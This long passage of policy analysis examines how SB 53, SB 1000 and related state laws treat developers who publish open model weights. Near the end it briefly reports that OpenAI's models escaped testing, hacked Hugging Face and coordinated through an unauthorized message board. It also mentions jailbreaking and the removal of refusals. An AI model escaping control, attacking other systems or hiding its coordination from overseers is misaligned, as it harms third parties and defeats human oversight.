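In *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, Ng thanked people who had campaigned for openness, including Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist. Such campaigners probably influenced Newsom, given his remark on 17 September. But the passages Ng quoted from the veto message were about evidence, and Newsom took no position on whether a developer should be responsible for modified copies of its model, so legislators drafting another bill would have to decide that.

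According to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), Newsom announced when he vetoed the bill that he was working with Fei-Fei Li and other researchers and industry leaders. Li had criticized the bill and written about open models.

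## What SB 53 kept and dropped for open-weight developers

The working group that Newsom announced with his veto published its recommendations, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), on 17 June 2025. The report sets out principles for future laws without arguing for or against any particular bill. Fei-Fei Li led the group with Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Joseph Gonzalez, who had signed the open letter asking for a veto of SB 1047, was a senior adviser, and Bengio and Lessig, who had supported the bill, reviewed a draft.

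### What the experts wrote about open models

The report discusses open models in one paragraph of its chapter on transparency. It says they benefit innovation, competition, privacy and science, but that malicious people may find them easier to misuse. It also cites a 2024 index in which open-weight developers disclosed more on average than closed ones, especially about how they built their models. But publishing weights does not guarantee such disclosure.

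Because developers often cannot tell how people use downloaded copies, the group suggested that websites hosting models could report how often people download them, and companies running models for customers could report how many people use them. These figures would measure how widely a model had spread, but not how people used it.

Newsom's expert group wrote in a footnote that policymakers may want to give different duties to a model's first developer and to whoever later modifies it, and that dealing with derivative models is essential to proportionate regulation. The group did not propose how to divide the duties. Many of the 60 or more responses to a March draft had discussed open and closed models, but the final report lists governance of these models among the topics outside its scope. Newsom had also taken no position on modified copies when he vetoed SB 1047.

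The group gave firmer advice on thresholds, warning against relying on training compute alone and against general measures of company size. It pointed out that DeepSeek had shown a small company can build a very influential model. SB 53 uses both measures: compute to identify the models, and revenue to identify the companies with the heaviest duties.

### From the July draft to the final law

On 9 July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that he was expanding SB 53, his next AI bill, into a transparency law based on the group's recommendations. *SB 53 FAQs*, an Effective Altruism Forum guide to an earlier draft of the bill, explains that a large developer's safety policy had to state whether the developer could promptly shut down copies of its models under its control. The developer did not have to keep that ability.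 The final law does not require the statement.

In September, California Assembly staff listed other changes that they said were meant to address opponents' concerns. Legislators dropped the independent audits that would have begun in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The maximum fine fell from $10 million, in the draft that the FAQs describe, to $1 million. In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) attributed the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

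### Which open-weight models the law covers

California's SB 53 (2025) applies to "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. A "frontier developer" is a person or company that has trained or started training one. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

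SB 53 keeps SB 1047's compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP but drops its cost condition, so falling prices will bring more models under the law. The FAQs list only OpenAI and xAI as known to have passed the threshold by mid-2025. The law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025) cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that about ten models will have passed it by 2026.

Many open-weight models are still too small to reach SB 53's training-compute threshold. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b uses only about 5 billion of its weights for each token. By the standard formula, it would have needed more than 3,000 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold, over 200 times as many as Meta used for Llama 3. The Carnegie Endowment noted in October 2025 that DeepSeek's latest models also fell below the threshold, although American government testers had found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak than similar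 models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is harder to place relative to the 10^26 FLOP threshold. If it uses all three trillion of its weights for every token, training on fewer than six trillion tokens is enough to reach the threshold. If it uses only some of its weights for each token, as gpt-oss-120b does, it would need more training tokens, about 167 trillion if 100 billion weights are in use.

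A company can also train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation. Bommasani and colleagues warned that this makes compute hard to count. SB 53 does not mention the compute used to build the larger model, so a company could probably keep a 10^27 FLOP model private and publish a distilled version that the law does not cover.

In the law's findings, legislators acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". Many open-weight models come from smaller companies or are behind the frontier.

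### Publishing weights counts as deployment

In 2024 Howard asked legislators to regulate deployment and leave the release of weights alone. SB 53 uses "deploy" for both, defining it as giving outsiders access to a frontier model "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". A customer who sends questions to a company's server can use the model but cannot copy it. "Modification" and "copying" fit published weights much better, so a company that publishes a frontier model's weights has deployed it.

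An exception covers giving a model to someone mainly to develop or evaluate it, so a company could send weights to a testing laboratory. The company would have trouble relying on the exception for a public download, even one labelled a research release, because anyone could take the weights for any purpose.

SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect "unreleased model weights" from theft, which implies that some weights will be released. The law doesn't prohibit releasing any model, however dangerous. It also doesn't require anyone to be able to shut a model down, and it doesn't hold developers responsible for what other people's versions do.

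### What the developer has to publish

Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report by the day it releases a model. The report gives the company's website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on use. An ordinary model card can serve as the report. A small laboratory that trained a frontier model could therefore release it without publishing any assessment of the model's dangers.

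A large frontier developer must also include in its report summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. SB 53 gives the public this information earlier than SB 1047 would have, because SB 1047's first compliance statement was not due until 30 days after release. But the developer may publish the report and the weights at the same time, in which case a reader who finds a serious flaw in the assessment will be too late to stop the release.

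Large developers also have to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" describing how they test for dangerous capabilities, what precautions they take, how they use outside assessors, and how they review the tests and precautions before deploying a model. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The harm must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

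Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 does not require developers to test how fine-tuning might change a model. An honest framework for an open-weight model would still have to address this, because anyone in the field can foresee that other people will remove the model's refusals. SB 53 also prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. A company might break that rule if it presented refusals as protection for its published weights while knowing how cheaply people can remove those refusals.

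The duty to follow the framework can restrict release only if the company's framework does. Suppose a large developer's framework promises not to publish a model's weights if a fine-tuned version could guide a novice through making a biological weapon. If the developer publishes such a model anyway, it has violated its framework and the state can fine it. But the developer may amend the framework first, and it has 30 days to publish the amended version and its reasons, so the weights could be public for weeks before anyone outside the company learned of the change.

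Precise promises also expose a developer to more legal risk than vague ones. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that it is still legally unclear what would count as violating a framework. Until a court decides, cautious lawyers have a reason to keep the wording vague.

### Incidents involving other people's copies

SB 53 requires more of open-weight developers than SB 1047 did in one respect, incident reporting. SB 1047 limited incident reports to models and derivatives that the developer controlled, a limit Mowshowitz had criticized. Under SB 53, a frontier developer that discovers a critical safety incident "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models" must report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24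 hours.

Those words apply no matter who runs the copy. If terrorists used a downloaded model to make a nerve agent and killed 60 people, the developer would probably have to report the attack once it learned of the model's role. It might argue that a heavily modified copy was no longer one of "its" models, but that argument would be weak if the dangerous knowledge came from the original. The duty begins when the developer discovers the incident, so it does not have to monitor what strangers do with the model. Members of the public can also report incidents.

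SB 53's definition of a reportable incident leaves out much of what people feared from open-weight models. If someone downloads a model and personally directs it in an attack on a power grid, a billion dollars of damage alone does not make the attack reportable, because SB 53 counts cyberattacks only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. SB 1047 had no such condition for attacks on critical infrastructure, and its damage threshold was half as high.

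In most cases, an incident must also have caused harm before a developer has to report it. If researchers find a cheap way to make a model dangerous six months after the model's release, the developer has no incident to report until somebody is hurt. It also does not have to revise its transparency report unless it deploys a new or substantially modified model. SB 1047 would have required a yearly review, and it would probably have required the developer to stop further downloads if the risk had become unreasonable.

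### Whistleblowers and penalties

SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they warn the Attorney General, federal officials or certain colleagues of a specific and substantial danger. Large developers must also give these employees a way to report concerns anonymously inside the company. Such a warning is most useful to the public before a company publishes weights, but the law gives the Attorney General no express power to stop the release.

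The whistleblower chapter covers risks from any general-purpose model a frontier developer makes, whatever its size, so it applies to some models that the transparency rules don't cover. If a company keeps its largest model private and publishes a smaller one, an employee who fears the smaller one is dangerous is still protected when reporting it.

Only the Attorney General can seek SB 53's civil penalties, and only against large frontier developers. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that could owe it. Under SB 1047, the cap for a first violation would have been at least $10 million, and the state could also have sought damages. An open-weight developer with less than $500 million in revenue faces no fine even if it publishes none of what SB 53 requires, though an employee it punishes for speaking up could sue.

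SB 53 leaves existing negligence law in place, and victims who sue a developer could use the developer's own framework as evidence of what the developer knew. Legislators wrote in their findings that safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care", but they did not turn this into a duty.

### A small firm that fine-tunes a released model

Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and publishes the weights. A firm with 20 employees downloads them, spends $200,000 on fine-tuning (about 2 × 10^23 FLOP at the prices used for SB 1047), and then sells access to its version.

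The new version is probably a frontier model, because SB 53 counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", and the total is just over 2 × 10^26 operations. The law firm Orrick also reads the threshold as including both in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Kilpatrick Townsend advises companies that "substantially modify" large models to treat the law as a near-term priority.

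The firm may still not be a frontier developer, because the definition requires that "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. The firm used 0.2% of that amount and somebody else did the rest of the training, so on a natural reading the firm has no duties under the law.

The definition's words about what "the person has used" would add nothing if the firm inherited all 2 × 10^26 FLOP, because anyone who trained a frontier model would automatically satisfy them. A lawyer could still argue for that reading, since the definition refers back to the counting rule, which includes the original run. But courts try to avoid readings that make words pointless, and the legislators wrote in their findings that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. The counting rule makes better sense as a way to stop a developer from splitting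 one model's training into several runs, each below the threshold.

The firm is therefore probably not a frontier developer. If a court disagreed, the firm would have to produce the short transparency report and incident reports and follow the whistleblower rules, but it would not need a safety framework or face the law's civil penalties. A mistake about its status would have been far more serious under SB 1047, because a fine-tuner that crossed the threshold took on all of a developer's duties.

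The favourable reading leaves a gap for large companies. A company with $50 billion in revenue but no frontier model of its own could download the same weights, spend $50 million making them much better at hacking, and publish the result. At those prices, $50 million buys 5 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to make the company a developer under SB 1047 but only half of what SB 53 requires. The company would not have to report on the new version, and neither would the first developer, since it did not deploy it.

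A company that already counts as a frontier developer because of another model, such as OpenAI, would however probably have to publish a report before deploying a frontier model it had built by fine-tuning someone else's weights. The law requires frontier developers to do this for each new frontier model, and does not require that the developer trained the model from scratch.

### SB 1047 and SB 53 compared

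The SB 1047 column describes the text that Newsom vetoed.

| Open-weight question | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Can a developer publish dangerous weights? | Not if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Yes, unless its own framework forbids it |
| Must it be able to shut models down? | Yes, the copies it controls | No |
| Must it take care over other people's versions? | Yes, up to the fine-tuning threshold | No |
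| When does a fine-tuner become a developer? | At 3 × 10^25 FLOP, if the cost exceeds $10 million | Probably above 10^26 FLOP of its own |
| Must it report an incident on a stranger's copy? | Probably not | Probably, once it discovers the incident |
| When must it publish its risk assessment? | Within 30 days after release | By the day of release, if it is a large developer |
| Must it hire an outside auditor? | Yes, every year from 2026 | No |

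SB 53 also kept CalCompute, the planned public computing cluster, though work on it again starts only if the state pays for it.

### How both sides of the 2024 dispute responded

Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which it thought less prescriptive than SB 1047. Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states, according to *California's SB 53*, a guide from the Future of Privacy Forum. But *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), quotes him as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough". ARI, an advocacy group that wanted stronger rules, objected that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies follow their frameworks and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

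Ball, who had opposed SB 1047 throughout, proposed with Ramakrishnan (2025) in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that frontier AI laws cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. SB 53 partly takes this approach, because its main duties depend on a company's revenue as well as its models. The approach suits open-weight developers because duties placed on a company do not pass to the people who download its weights. One weakness, which Bommasani and colleagues described, is that a small company can release a dangerous model.

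OpenAI opposed SB 53 but later asked California to strengthen it. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company made the request in August 2026, after its own models escaped testing and hacked Hugging Face. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the hack and that Wiener called that a mistake. Hugging Face hosts open-weight models, but the failure was in OpenAI's control of its own systems.

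Anthropic's endorsement and ARI's criticism concerned how prescriptive the law was and whether anyone could verify compliance. Neither organization cited open release as a reason. The two clauses that had divided safety supporters in 2024 were gone, so people could support or oppose SB 53 without taking a position on whether developers should publish very capable models. That made agreement easier, but it is not evidence that anyone changed their mind about open release.

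### Compliance since January 2026

Outsiders can see only part of how open-weight developers have complied. Frameworks and transparency reports are public, though companies may redact them to protect trade secrets or security. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first anonymized summary until 1 January 2027. A developer that has reported no incidents may have had none, failed to discover them, or ignored the law.

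Even the list of companies that must comply is unsettled. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a November report on putting SB 53 into practice, lists which companies to cover among the choices California still has to make. Ball was one of the report's advisers. The state's Department of Technology must consult the open-source community, among others, and recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definitions, but only the Legislature can change them.

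SB 53 makes no exception for foreign developers, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) summarises it as applying to every large frontier developer. A Chinese company with enough revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP would appear to have to publish a framework and a full transparency report if it offered the weights to Californians. But the Attorney General could have difficulty collecting a fine from a company with no office or assets in the United States.

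California could put more pressure on the American websites that distribute such a company's weights, but SB 53 imposes no duties on them. Legislators did not adopt the working group's suggestion that hosts report downloads. Those reports would at least have shown how many people had downloaded a model whose developer had published no risk assessment.

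## Disputes over released models since SB 53

California regulates websites that distribute model weights through its AI Transparency Act, a law about fake images and recordings. The Act, which took effect on 2 August 2026, requires companies to put hidden labels in the images, video and audio their AI systems produce. Each label identifies the company, the system and the time of creation. In 2026, State Senator Josh Becker proposed changes to the Act in a bill, SB 1000. The changes raised a question familiar from 2024 about what the original developer has to do if someone obtains a model and removes its labelling.

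The dangers in this case were deepfake pornography, scams and election disinformation, all much smaller than the disasters SB 1047 addressed. The Act doesn't require labels on text, so it has little effect on models that only write prose or code. But legislators did consider open models. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026) notes that people had exploited open-source models to make deepfake pornography cheaper and easier to produce.

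### The clause on licences

Under the original clause, in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3*, a company that licensed its system had to require the licensee by contract to keep the labelling working. If the company learned that a licensee had disabled the labelling, it had to revoke the licence, and the licensee had to stop using the system. Legislators changed the clause three times in 2026. The 48-hour deadline comes from a Senate analysis, the California Legislature's *SB 1000 (Becker)*.

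| Version | What a company had to do once it knew a licensee had disabled the labelling | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Before SB 1000 | Revoke the licence | 96 hours |
| Spring 2026 draft | Revoke the licence | 48 hours |
| 9 June draft | End the licensee's authorization, if the licensee was identifiable | 72 hours |
| Signed 30 September | End the authorization, or notify the licensee and report unresolved cases to the state | 72 hours |

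The June draft added that companies did not have to monitor their licensees. The Senate had passed the bill 33–1, and a week after the June changes the Assembly committee recorded no opposition.

Later that month GitHub, Microsoft's code-sharing site, joined Mozilla, Hugging Face and the image-generator developer Black Forest Labs in asking for amendments. GitHub argued that open-source licences are perpetual and irrevocable so that people can build on each other's work without fear of losing permission. A developer that had published a model under such a licence could not obey the clause. The coalition also thought revocation unnecessary, because the Act already applied directly to developers who modified a system and deployed it. It preferred a European Union code of practice which, GitHub said, only requires developers to inform downstream users through their documentation.

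### Whether an open-source licence can end

The Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that defends free software, disagreed strongly. It published a template letter for supporters to send to legislators. The letter, *California AI Transparency Act amendment under consideration in SB 1000*, reported "no fatal flaws" in the bill for open source. Kühn (2026) set out the Conservancy's detailed argument in *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*.

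Kühn argued that the dispute was moot because no widely used generative AI system is open source; they all run as services on secret software. He added that GitHub had not named any system that the Act kept anyone from distributing. But he wrote on 3 July, a month before the Act took effect, so the lack of examples proves little. Some developers also publish the weights of image models under standard open-source licences while keeping the training data private. The promise not to revoke those licences covers the weights whether or not the whole system counts as open source.

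He also pointed out that permissive licences, such as the MIT licence, let a company add its own terms when it distributes a work. A company could therefore publish a model under the MIT licence plus a term about labelling. This would work for a new release, but not for copies the company had already licensed without the term. Users of the new release would also not get the unconditional permission they expect from such a licence.

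Finally, Kühn argued that the GNU General Public License (GPL) could accommodate the California clause. The GPL requires anyone who distributes a program to pass on the same freedoms, but it already ends for people who violate it. It also bars people from distributing a work if they cannot obey both the licence and another legal obligation. Kühn seems to be right, but in the case he describes everyone in the chain has to stop distributing the model, which would do little to reassure a developer who wants to publish one.

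WITNESS (2026), an organization that helps people record and preserve video evidence, found Kühn persuasive and asked legislators to keep the clause. It wrote that once a licensee has removed the labels, ending the licence is "the only tool available" to stop the licensee from continuing. Mowshowitz had wanted a similar fallback in 2024 for when precautions before release fail. Ending a licence makes further use unlawful, but the copy still works, and somebody has to find the user and go to court. WITNESS also reported that labels often disappear during ordinary edits such as cropping, so the clause would have dealt with only part of the problem.

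### What the Legislature passed

Newsom signed SB 1000 on 30 September, and it took effect immediately. Under the enacted text, which CalMatters reproduces, a company no longer has to use a licence that it can end. It has to tell licensees about their duties when it grants the licence. If it later learns that an identifiable licensee has changed the system in a way that breaks the Act, it can either end the authorization or send a notice. A licensee that receives a notice has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using and sharing it, and to report which it did. If the licensee does neither, or sends no report, the company has to inform the Attorney General.

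Suppose a company publishes an image model under an irrevocable licence, then reads on a design studio's blog that the studio has disabled the labelling. The company can send the studio a notice and leave the licence in place. The two deadlines total one week. If the studio ignores the notice, the company reports the studio, and the state can seek $5,000 per violation. If an anonymous stranger had disabled the labelling, the company would have had nobody to notify and no duty to look for them.

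Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) describes the new process as a replacement for revocation. The coalition therefore got its main request, although California's version is much stricter than the European one GitHub described, since the company has to contact the licensee individually and may have to involve the state. A notice also has more force than ending the licence in one respect, because the Act requires a notified licensee to comply or stop but doesn't require this of a licensee whose authorization the company has only ended. Against that licensee, the company would have to rely on copyright or contract law.

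This is the clearest rule California has adopted on a developer's obligations for copies it no longer controls. It suits a harm that builds up over thousands of images, where a week's delay is tolerable. It would be almost useless against someone building a biological weapon, who needs to succeed only once and would ignore the letter. SB 1047 dealt with harms of that kind, so its most important duties applied before release.

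SB 1000 also removed the Act's threshold of one million monthly users. The Act now covers anyone who produces a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California, including a hobbyist who posts a fine-tuned image model. The labels must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", but only "to the extent it is technically feasible". A person with the weights can delete the code that adds a label, or fine-tune the model to stop producing a watermark. Because of the feasibility condition, open-weight developers probably don't have to prevent this, though a court might still expect them to publish the model with labelling switched on.

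From 1 January 2027, the Act will also prohibit websites that offer weights for download from knowingly offering a system that does not add the labels. When legislators wrote that rule in 2025, it covered only systems with more than a million users. That threshold is gone, so the rule now covers small developers' models too. It also covers foreign models on American sites such as Hugging Face, which gives California some influence over developers it could not easily fine. Sites may respond by asking every uploader to promise that the model complies, or by removing models they are unsure about.

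### New York, Illinois and the auditing laws

New York came closest to reviving SB 1047's restriction on release. In June 2025 its legislators passed a version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that barred developers from deploying any frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Publishing the weights would presumably have counted as deployment. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the removal of that ban before she signed the bill in December. California's governor had already rejected the same idea when he vetoed SB 1047.

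The amended RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows SB 53. A large open-weight developer must publish a safety framework and a report by the day of release, and must report a serious incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The act does not make the developer responsible for taking care over versions of its model that other people modify. Accredited colleges are exempt when they do academic research, which protects universities that publish weights.

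Illinois went further on verification. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the state's law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law uses the same threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and its most significant requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue (Cooley, 2026). The basic release report can be part of an ordinary model card, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. A large developer's framework must also cover the security of its "unreleased model weights" (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026), so the law, like SB 53, allows for weights that a company releases.

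The main addition is a yearly independent audit of large developers, starting in 2028. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that advocates had also wanted audits in the California and New York laws, and that the delay gives auditors about a year and a half to develop the expertise they need. Like the audits in SB 1047, these may come too late to affect a model whose weights are already public. The summary of the enrolled bill in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists no ban on release or duty concerning modified copies.

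California's two AI auditing laws, which Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, do not yet require anything of open-weight developers. SB 813 requires a state agency to approve "independent verification organizations" that can assess AI systems, using criteria the agency must write by 2028. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors, which must be fully running by 2029, according to de Boer in *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*. Although neither law requires developers to hire an auditor, one that planned to publish a model's weights might still want to, because an auditor could try to fine-tune the model into something dangerous before release, when the company could still withhold them. The results might also help the company defend itself against a later negligence suit.

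The state laws have attracted fairly broad support. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points to signs of a consensus on published safety frameworks. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, although AEI generally favours limited government. As with SB 53, people can support these laws without taking a position on open release.

### Federal action

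The federal government may still override these laws. In December 2025, President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy, and the department announced a litigation task force the following month. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that leading AI executives met Trump in September 2026 and endorsed an approach based on self-regulation.

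Federal preemption of the state frontier laws would have a limited effect on open-weight developers, because none of those laws restricts what they can release. Large developers would no longer have to publish frameworks or pay for audits, and states would stop receiving incident reports about downloaded copies. Developers could still face negligence claims unless Congress also preempted state negligence law. Preemption would have mattered much more to them if SB 1047 had become law, because it could have removed that bill's duty to take care over derivatives of their models.

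Two members of Congress, one from each party, have proposed something closer to the Illinois law. Their discussion draft, the "Great American AI Act", would have the federal government license verification organizations and require large frontier developers to hire one to audit them, according to DLA Piper (2026). The timing of the audit would again be crucial for open-weight models, because having to pass one before release would restrict developers much more than being audited afterwards.

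The draft AI Kill Switch Act of July 2026 would face the same practical limit as SB 1047's shutdown requirement.

### When the leading open models are Chinese

In 2024, people who argued about the next large open-weight model were usually thinking of Meta, a California company that the state could easily sue. By 2026, the best open-weight models came from China. Moonshot estimated that its Kimi K3.1 Pro was at least three months behind the leading closed models, though the gap varies by task.

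The gap limits what an American rule on release could achieve. The leading American companies already keep the weights of their most capable models private, so a ban on risky releases would mostly affect companies that wanted to publish a model no better than the Chinese ones. Those releases add the least danger. The ban would matter much more if a leading American company decided to publish its best model, because that would give everyone abilities that open-weight developers had not expected to reach for months. But no state law could stop Chinese companies from reaching the same level later.

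Another approach is to prepare for dangerous models that anyone can download. Greenblatt wanted developers to wait until the world was robust enough for such models, and governments can help make it so. *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists the bills Newsom signed on 30 September, including one that requires gene synthesis companies to verify their customers and check the genetic material they send out. This could stop someone trying to make a virus, whichever model they used for advice and whichever country it came from. Hacking has no comparable checkpoint because an attacker needs only a computer, so defenders have to find and fix the flaws first.

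### Where the 2024 camps stand

Few, if any, participants in the 2024 dispute appear to have publicly changed sides on open release. Mozilla and Hugging Face objected to SB 1047 and then to SB 1000, though in the second case they were defending open-source licences and did not dispute that modified systems should carry labels. EleutherAI, which signed the 2024 letter with them, was not one of the four companies in the 2026 coalition, but its director, Stella Biderman, was still defending wide access that August. Dean Ball has since joined OpenAI, according to the contributor list in the report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, but this is not evidence that his opinion has changed.

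The two camps now agree more about the technical facts. Dan Hendrycks and a Hugging Face researcher both co-authored the 2026 paper by Casper and colleagues on the limits of safeguards. But the paper's advice on staged release and Thinking Machines' policy both leave the decision to the developer, so neither would stop a company that tested its models poorly or did not care.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues expect many governments to want confidence that a model has passed appropriate safety tests before allowing its deployment. Making this a condition of release would revive much of what SB 1047 required, and would matter most for open weights. The improvements they recommend for California in their summary concern evaluation, incident reporting and AI that automates AI research, but not open release.

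Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, joined the sponsors of the New York and Illinois laws in calling on leading companies to slow the development of more powerful models until safety research catches up, with outsiders verifying that they comply. His office published the call as *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*. The lawmakers were responding to new details of the Hugging Face hack, including that OpenAI's agents had coordinated through an unauthorized message board. The announcement does not mention open weights.

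A pact of this kind would affect open models anyway. If American companies slowed down and Chinese ones did not, the gap between their models would shrink, and the world's most capable models might soon be ones anybody could download. If the Chinese companies joined, the signatories would have to decide whether members could keep publishing weights.
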